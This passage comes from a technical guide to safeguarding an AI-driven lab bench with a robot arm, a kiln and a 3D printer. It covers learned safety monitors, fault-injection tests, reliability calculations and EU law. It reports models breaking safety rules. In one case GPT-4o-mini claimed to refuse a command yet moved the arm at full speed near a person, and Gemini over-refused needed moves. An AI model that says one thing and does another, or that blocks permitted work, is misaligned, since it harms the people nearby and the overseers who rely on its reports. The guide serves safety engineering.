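At one hazard a week, a 3% miss rate means one missed hazard every 33 weeks, or about 180 per million hours. The protective stop on an arm like this one must normally have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The comparison is rough because the standard counts device failures, not misjudged scenes, but the gap is too large for this difference to matter.

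Adding a second monitor with the same error rates can reduce either kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes the two monitors make mistakes independently.

| What stops the bench | False stops | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 14 a day | 3% |
| Either of two monitors | 29 a day | 0.09% |
| Both monitors together | 1 a week | 5.9% |

PREVENT's second image model can cancel an alarm from the first, as in the last row. This avoids needless calls to a chemist, but if the second model classifies broken glass as harmless, the robot keeps working.

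More frequent checks would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. A monitor that started a new 6.7-second check as soon as the last one finished would make about 12,900 checks a day. If 1% of those checks raised a false alarm, the monitor would stop the bench about 129 times a day.

### Recognising a hazard and choosing a response

A monitor also has to judge how dangerous a scene is. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on this with 164 laboratory tasks. The models received pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and had to list the hazards, explain them and propose a safe plan, which could mean refusing the task. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7 out of 100, while trained people scored 87.3.

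The score averages several measures. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors that experts had marked, but only 41.8% of the factors it listed were on the experts' list. As a monitor, it would miss hazards and raise many unnecessary alarms. In scenes of moderate or high risk, it rated the danger too low 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people.

Multiple-choice scores did not reliably predict scores on the open tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but scored 41.7 and 51.2 on the open tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on both. Sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras improved results, so a builder can improve a monitor by moving the camera closer to the hazard.

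*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an agent's next action before the robot carries it out. A vision-language model lists the objects in view, retrieves similar dangerous situations and writes a short rule that a program can run, such as one forbidding the agent to switch on a microwave with a metal fork inside. The monitor also checks earlier steps, so it can require the agent to turn a stove off within two steps of turning it on.

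In a simulated household, agents without a monitor carried out 84% of the hazardous instructions they received. With the *RoboSafe* monitor, this fell to 5%, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 96% to 89%. Another monitor, ThinkSafe, let through 8% of the hazardous instructions but blocked so many harmless actions that agents completed only 24% of the safe tasks.

*RoboSafe* did much worse on long tasks where the danger came from the order or timing of the steps. Agents planned 37% of these tasks safely with the monitor and 10% without it. An overnight bench job with a firing, several prints and an arm moving between them is closer to these tasks than to a single hazardous instruction.

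The researchers also tried the monitor on a small six-jointed arm. It stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube onto a figure lying below. Both were staged demonstrations with no reported number of trials, so no error rate can be calculated. The arm stopped only after it had picked up the object each time, so it was still holding the knife at the end of the first demonstration.

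Once a monitor has found a hazard, it may also have to decide where the robots should go. Chemist Eye's other headline figure, 95%, is the success rate for these decisions. After a simulated accident, the better model chose safe positions for the three robots in 19 of 20 trials, and the other model did so in 8 of 20. Before either model chose, an ordinary program had ruled out every position too close to a person or hazard.

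In the fire tests, the two models chose safe positions in 36 of 40 trials when given the filtered list. When given every position, they did so in only 11 of 40 and often sent robots close to the fire. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models can't yet be trusted to make safety decisions on their own, but are promising for alerting people. On the bench, a fixed list of safe parking positions would handle most of this task without a model.

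### The dispute over learned safety devices

Barez argues that safety should be separate from the AI model's decisions, because a robot shouldn't rely on a chatbot's reasoning when it swings a metal arm near someone's face. The opposing argument is that the model itself has to understand danger, because fixed limits can't account for context. Barez's own example of a kettle supports this. The robot tilts it the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on movement alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

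Google DeepMind has put a lot of work into the second approach. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduces its ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which tests whether models know, for example, that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. She calls this a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. She also describes combining such abilities with traditional physical safety measures, so Google is not proposing to remove the emergency stop.

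The company's terms of use are more cautious than its announcements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, forbids users from relying on it for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that an earlier model's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms of use therefore rule out replacing the bench's light curtain with ER 2, however accurate the model is.

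The evidence supports the claim that fixed rules miss context. In the *RoboSafe* tests, a monitor using rules that people had written in advance let agents carry out 66% of the hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Nobody can write a rule for every object in a household. A laboratory bench is easier to write rules for because the builder can restrict which objects and tools are on it, but a visitor may still leave a solvent bottle beside the kiln.

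Language models are unreliable at enforcing simple numerical limits. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave language models five safety rules and control of a humanoid robot's tools. One rule limited the robot to 30% of its full speed when a person was within a metre, and another stopped it when a person was within half a metre. The main test used scripted commands and made-up sensor readings. Over 500 commands with the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times and GPT-4o-mini 19 times. Qwen3 8B, a small model running locally, broke them 156 times.

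In one case, GPT-4o-mini output text rejecting a command but still moved the robot at the full requested speed, with a person 0.6 m away. The models also stopped work unnecessarily. The robot should have slowed to 30% on 17 occasions in each session, but Gemini slowed it to that level fewer than twice on average and refused to move it on most of the others. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, and the robot stopped responding.

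These are small or older models, and better ones would probably break fewer rules. The delay is harder to fix. The cloud models typically took about four to six seconds to respond to a command, and the local one took a little over a second. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed monitors should enforce the numerical limits, while models should judge matters such as whether a robot is handing over a tool blade-first. The first recommendation follows directly from their results, but the second, though reasonable, is untested because all five of their rules were numerical.

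Google's newer results show progress but don't include enough data to calculate a miss rate. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model identifies when an event happens in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. They present this as the speed needed to operate robots safely. An error of that size may be acceptable for stopping a coffee pour, but if the bench arm stopped 0.96 seconds late, it and the walking person would get another 2.5 metres closer.

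Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. According to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it raised the share of tasks completed safely by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The report doesn't give the earlier shares. If the share near people was 60%, a 43% relative increase would bring it to 86%, leaving about one task in seven unsafe. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the model also runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

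Refusals are improving faster. UA.News reports that a system using the newer Gemini 4 Argon model acted safely in 98.8% of tests with disguised dangerous requests, compared with 73.5% for ER 2. This result weakens Barez's point about film scripts, though a refusal can't stop an arm that is already moving.

Both sides agree that a model should not be the last line of protection, and they differ mainly on how far to rely on it for everything else. Barez has the better case on distance to a person, kiln temperature and grip force, because a cheap sensor measures each of these directly. An imperfect monitor is still better than none for hazards that may have no such sensor, such as a knife in the gripper or plastic in the kiln.

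### Hazards that monitor and controller both miss

A monitor adds little if it overlooks the same things as the model it supervises. Sun and colleagues found that models concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Veeramani and colleagues' first image model also mostly failed on small transparent objects. The two groups used very different kinds of models, so a monitor and a VLA from different companies may still both miss a clear glass vial.

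Suppose two monitors each still miss 3% of hazards, but two thirds of the missed hazards are transparent objects that neither can recognise. If the bench stops when either monitor raises an alarm, the pair would miss about 2% of hazards, over 20 times the 0.09% in the table.

A camera shared by the VLA and its monitor creates another common-cause failure. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by the group Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials. This rose to 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. Steam on the bench camera could similarly make the VLA more dangerous while making the monitor less able to detect the danger.

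Safety rules written as code still depend on what the model perceives. *RoboSafe*'s rule about metal in a microwave can catch a fork only if the model has listed it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of AI-controlled robots, write more generally that checking a scene requires perception by AI systems that may themselves be unsafe. Their claim that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact is too broad for industrial robots, whose main standard also considers what the robot is carrying, such as a hot bolt.

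The best remedy is to add a sensor that works on a different principle from the camera. PREVENT's gas sensor can detect vapour from a spill hidden under a sheet of paper, which a camera can't see. The gas sensor's readings for isopropanol often stayed below the alarm threshold, but a camera doesn't have that weakness.

### Giving the monitor a limited job

Ding and colleagues added a laser scanner to their humanoid's work cell, but nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the other protections. They therefore used it to supplement the light curtain and left it out of the safety calculation. A learned monitor on the bench should also be only a supplement, with the builder setting the separation distance and the kiln's limit as if the monitor didn't exist.

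Like the agent, the monitor may request a stop but must not be able to cancel one. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is near and resumes work automatically once the area is clear. On the bench, an automatic restart would bypass the reset button.

The response should also depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Slowing the arm for a few seconds disrupts almost nothing, so the monitor can do this whenever it suspects a hazard. Aborting a seven-hour firing ruins the samples, so if an image of the kiln looks suspicious, the monitor could first alert someone, then switch off the heat if nobody answers within a minute or two. If the smoke detector trips, the power goes off at once, whatever the camera shows.

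## Testing the protections and deciding whether to run

The kiln's independent limit might not trip once in ten years of normal firing, so nobody would notice if it had stopped working. To test it, someone has to cause the fault it protects against, in conditions where a failed test does no harm.

### Four stages

The acceptance procedure for the bench has four stages, and each relies on protections that the previous one has tested.

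1. **Each protection alone.** The agent and the VLA stay off. A person runs the machines from their own panels and causes one fault at a time.
2. **With the models connected.** The heater supplies stay locked off, and the VLA drives a simulated arm. The tester checks that neither model can change a limit, clear a latched fault or restart a machine.
3. **At reduced speed and heat.** The arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s and the kiln stays below 200 °C, with a person at the emergency stop.
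4. **Unattended.** The machines run in an empty room, one at a time at first. On the first night the kiln fires alone, with the arm's power locked off.

In the second stage, the tester should ask the agent to raise the force limit and also send the forbidden commands directly from the agent's own account. If the tester only asks, a cautious model may refuse, and the test won't show whether the controller would have accepted the command.

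The arm moves slowly in the third stage because a person needs about a second to notice a problem and press the stop button. The arm travels 26 cm before it stops when moving at 0.25 m/s, but 1.15 m at 1.0 m/s. The builder then raises the speed and temperature in steps. The last supervised runs have to be at full speed and full heat because some faults, such as an overheating connector, appear only under those conditions.

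The builder should write down every pass limit before the tests begin. Otherwise, they could easily accept a limit device that trips at 180 °C when it should trip at 150 °C.

### Faults to provoke

The pass limits below come from the bench's own speeds, powers and distances, so another machine needs its own.

| Fault | How to cause it safely | Expected result | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln controller loses its sensor | Unplug the thermocouple during a 100 °C hold | Error code, heating stops | No heater current after 10 s |
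| Kiln limit loses its sensor | Unplug the limit's own thermocouple | Its contactor opens | Open within 5 s, and still open after reconnection |
| Kiln relay stuck on | Bridge the relay, with the limit lowered to 150 °C | Limit cuts the power | No current by 160 °C |
| Nozzle too hot | Replace the second thermistor with a resistor that imitates a hot one | Relay cuts the printer's supply | Within 2 s |
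| Frozen image | Keep resending one image while the arm moves at 0.69 m/s toward a foam block | Arm stops, latched fault | Within 0.45 m of its position in that image |
| Network cut | Unplug the cable during a 100 °C hold | Watchdog turns off the heat | Within 5 min, and nothing starts after reconnection |
| Person in the exclusion zone | Push a soft dummy through the light curtain | Arm stops and waits for a reset | Within 0.4 s, ten times out of ten |
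| Trapped hand | Put a padded force sensor under the gripper | Arm backs off, latched fault | Never above 280 N, below 140 N within 0.5 s |
| Power cut | Switch off the supply while the arm holds 2 kg | Brakes hold, nothing restarts | Part still in the gripper, less than 1 cm of sag |
| Smoke | Spray test aerosol at the detector | Printer's supply goes off | Within 10 s of the alarm |

The stuck-relay test needs the most care. An electrician fits the bridge with the kiln isolated, and someone stands at the isolating switch throughout the test. At full power, the model kiln heats from 20 to 150 °C in 17 minutes. By then it is gaining about 7 K a minute, so the limit has about 80 seconds to act before the test fails. Afterwards, the electrician removes the bridge and a second person checks that it is gone, because a forgotten bridge would create the same fault that the test simulates.

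This test shows that the limit can interrupt the full 33 amps, but not that it would trip at 1,250 °C. To check the trip temperature, the tester replaces the thermocouple with a calibrator, an instrument that produces the same small voltage as a thermocouple at any chosen temperature. The contactor should open when the simulated temperature reaches 1,250 °C.

Unplugging a thermocouple imitates a clean break, which is easy to detect. To imitate a thermocouple that has slipped out of place, the tester leaves the controller's thermocouple outside the cold kiln and starts a 100 °C firing, with the limit still at 150 °C. The controller heats at full power, and the limit should trip after about 17 minutes. A program that compares the two thermocouples should end the firing well before that.

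The frozen-image test also needs two versions, one where the frame counter stops and one where it keeps counting. The dummy should go through in black clothing, in a reflective vest and close to the floor. Nobody should take the dummy's place, no matter how many times the arm has stopped.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to make safety functions testable by the user where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed to test them and, where appropriate, the test procedures.

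### How engineers state reliability

Ten successful stops out of ten are weak evidence that a light curtain is reliable, because one that failed 26% of the time would still pass such a test one time in 20. Engineers therefore calculate the reliability of a safety function from its design and from failure data for its parts, and use tests to find mistakes in the particular machine.

Two standards define the usual grades. ISO 13849, written for machinery, has performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that must work often or continuously, each grade in both standards corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures.

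| One dangerous failure in | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | a | None |
| 100,000 to 333,000 hours | b | SIL 1 |
| 333,000 to 1 million hours | c | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 10 million hours | d | SIL 2 |
| 10 to 100 million hours | e | SIL 3 |

SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3, has no equivalent in ISO 13849.

Under ISO 13849, the grade depends on this number as well as on whether the function has one channel or two, how many of its own faults it detects, and how well the design resists common-cause failure. The grade applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the part that cuts the power, so a protective stop that combines a level e light curtain with a cheap household relay does not reach level e.

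A function that has to act less than once a year, like the kiln's limit, is assigned a SIL based on the probability that it fails when needed. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for SIL 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for SIL 2. A limit that fails one time in 100 is on the border between the two.

### Why trials of the model can't supply the proof

A company would need an extremely long record of trials without an accident to show that its VLA is safe enough for the arm to run without a light curtain.

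If each trial has a probability *p* of a dangerous failure, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and a thousand show that it is below about 0.3%. The same rule works for hours of operation. The limit for the arm's protective stop is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To match it, the VLA would have to run for three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years of continuous operation on one bench. One failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

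A manufacturer with 1,000 arms running day and night could collect three million hours in 125 days. But the model would have to stay the same throughout, and the result would apply only to work similar to what the arms did. If none of them worked near a kiln, for example, the result would not cover a bench with a kiln on it. A simulator can produce the hours much faster, but it gives the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on real arms.

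Supervised trials are still worth running because they reveal the common faults. A VLA that knocks over one print in 50 on average will almost certainly knock one over within 300 jobs.

The kiln's limit has a much easier target to meet than the VLA. To show that it fails less than one time in 100, it has to trip about 300 times without a failure, which an automatic test rig can do in a few days. However, this test does not show whether a contactor will still open after it has sat closed and warm for a year.

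### Adding up the layers

A builder can reach a very low failure rate by combining protections that are each only moderately reliable. Suppose the kiln's controller develops a fault that would cause a runaway once every two years, and the limit fails one time in 100:

runaways per year = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

That is one runaway in 200 years, or 1.75 million hours. Among 200 such kilns, about one a year would run away.

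The multiplication is valid only if the limit is no more likely to fail during a controller fault than at any other time. A shared thermocouple breaks this condition. Suppose the limit uses the controller's thermocouple, and one controller fault in five starts when that thermocouple slips out or reads too low. The limit gets the same false reading, so these faults cause 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 runaways a year. The other faults add 0.004, for a total of one runaway in just under ten years, even though the limit device is as reliable as before.

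Separate thermocouples remove the largest common cause of failure, but others remain. A power surge can damage both the controller and the limit, a hot control box can weld both contactors, and one technician can make the same wiring mistake twice. If 2% of controller faults also disable the limit, the kiln has one runaway in 67 years instead of one in 200. A limit ten times as reliable would extend this only to 95 years. Moving the limit to its own box, with its own power supply, would probably help more.

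ISO 13849 requires designers to score their precautions against common causes of failure. They get points for measures such as separating the cables, using different technologies in the two channels and protecting against surges, and need at least 65 out of 100. The 2% in the example is an assumption, and a builder of a single bench will rarely have data to replace it. Checking whether each possible event could disable both devices is usually more useful than trying to refine that figure.

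### How often to test

A limit that has failed silently stays broken until the next test. On average, the failure happens halfway between two tests, so the chance that the limit is broken at any given moment is about

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the limit breaks once in 50 years and someone tests it every year, the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%, the one time in 100 used above. The table shows the results for other test intervals, assuming a controller fault every two years.

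| Time between tests | Limit broken when needed | One runaway in, no common causes | One runaway in, 2% common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08% | 2,400 years | 96 years |
| Three months | 0.25% | 800 years | 89 years |
| One year | 1% | 200 years | 67 years |
| Five years | 5% | 40 years | 29 years |

Testing every three months is a reasonable choice for the kiln. Monthly tests would gain little unless the builder also reduced the common causes.

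The test has to exercise the whole chain. Pressing a button that only lights a lamp on the limit device leaves the contactor untested, and the chance that the contactor has failed keeps growing. The bench's program should also block unattended firings when a test is overdue.

A learned model affects this calculation by changing how often the limit has to act. Suppose the bench has no command checker and the agent sends 1,832 °C once a month. If there are no common causes, this leads to about one runaway in 55 years. Multiplying 12 commands a year by the 0.01 chance that the limit fails would give one every eight years, which overstates the rate because the first runaway reveals the broken limit and someone replaces it. Runaways therefore can't happen more often than the limit breaks. The agent's mistakes make the kiln almost four times as dangerous and ruin a load of samples every month.

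### What calls for a retest

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or tool | Second and third stages |
| Heavier load or new gripper | Stopping time, contact force, power cut |
| Moved furniture or machines | Dummy tests, blind spots, distances from the kiln |
| New firmware or a replaced part | Every first-stage test on that machine |
| A trip, a fault or a near miss | The protection involved, then the stage in which it happened |

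Even a small prompt change, such as telling an agent to finish before morning, can alter how it trades speed against caution, and a new tool may let it bypass the command checker. These changes don't affect a hardware fault such as a welded relay, so the first-stage tests remain valid.

The company that runs a remote model may also replace it without telling the laboratory. The builder should request a fixed version where the company offers one. The translating program can record the version name given in each reply and block unattended work if it differs from the version that passed the tests. This won't catch a change made under the same name, so repeating a short set of standard requests every week is a useful extra check.

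### Whether the bench may run alone

One named person should decide, separately for each machine, whether to run it. A runaway in a well-placed kiln is unlikely to burn down the building, so one every 67 years may be acceptable for a single workshop. A company with 500 identical kilns would have one about every seven weeks, so it should aim for a much lower rate per kiln.

The printer can run overnight if it stands on something that can't burn and its smoke detector cuts the mains. The arm should run at night only behind a locked door, with a switch that stops the arm if someone opens the door.

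### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines that companies build for their own use as well as those they sell, so a laboratory that assembles the bench counts as its manufacturer.

The rules exempt machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A bench that fires samples every night for years would be hard to call temporary. The rules cover the 3D printer because the European Union's exclusion for ordinary office machines does not include printers that make three-dimensional products. A kiln without powered moving parts does not meet the definition of machinery by itself, but it may count as part of the bench if all three machines work as one.

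Several requirements match the tests above. Losing a network connection or connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer must enable the machine to record data on its software-based safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

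The strictest procedure applies to safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. A notified body, which is an outside body authorised by a member state, must assess them. If a machine contains such a system, the assessment covers only that system. An ordinary light curtain is in a less strict category. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers in that category can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.

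The VLA on the bench moves the arm but has no safety function, so under this rule it would not normally need assessment by a notified body. A learned camera monitor that replaced the light curtain would need that assessment if it counts as self-evolving.

It is unclear whether the outside assessment is required for a model that stops learning after training, as most do. According to the regulation's preamble, the assessment should not apply to software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A trained network with fixed parameters only partly fits that description, because it no longer learns but nobody programmed its behaviour. Intertek (2025), which sells certification, interprets the rule broadly, to include systems that learned before deployment if their design lets them adapt their behaviour based on that learning. The Commission's official guide may settle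 the question, although it won't be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group writing the official guide had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions as of October 2026. Until that text is approved, a builder can avoid the problem by using conventional devices for every safety function and treating the learned monitor as an extra.

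### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Machinery containing AI was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely ended this overlap in July 2026. The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French occupational risk body, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

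The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the preamble, automation or convenience alone doesn't count. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA that swings a 20 kg arm arguably meets that second criterion, so its maker can't assume that the new requirements don't apply.

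A machine sold between January 2027 and August 2028 therefore has to meet the Machinery Regulation, but may not have to meet the new AI requirements. The Commission's expert group also heard in April 2026 that existing harmonised standards only partly cover the new AI and cybersecurity requirements.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) as a technical report, which informs designers but sets no requirements they can certify against. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The example bench uses conventional safety functions, which is the easiest arrangement to justify because the proof doesn't depend on the model.

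ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. It plans for the second part to give guidance on architectures and methods for the same kinds of use. The third part, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can change considerably, so it is risky to design to one as if it were final.

### Who is liable

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. The old rules still apply to a kiln sold in 2024, even if it burns someone in 2028.

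To establish liability, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), an article in a legal directory, software now counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may still be liable.

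Suppose the agent sends a wrong temperature, the limit fails to trip, and a technician is burned. The technician could claim against the limit's maker if the limit was defective, and against the agent's provider if the agent was. According to the European Parliament's summary, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable alongside the component's maker, and an importer may be liable for goods from outside the EU. Only individuals can claim, so the laboratory could not use the directive to recover the price of its kiln. A claim against the technician's employer would fall under national law on workplace accidents.

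The laboratory can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a machine outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for the duty to assess safety. Under that regulation, a change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls or new measures for its stability or strength. Connecting a VLA to an arm that then needs a light curtain wired into its safety controller would probably meet this test, but changing the agent's prompt rarely would.

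*The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. The manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if a faulty update caused it or a necessary safety update never came. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment when deciding whether it is defective, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

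The directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage in October. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software similarly, but the consultation runs until January 2027 and the law has not changed yet.

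The test records could matter in court. If a claim is plausible, a judge can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. A builder should keep the pass limits, the measured results, the model version and the name of the person who approved each stage. Claims for injuries that take years to appear can come up to 25 years later, so the builder should also keep a copy of the records somewhere other than the bench computer.
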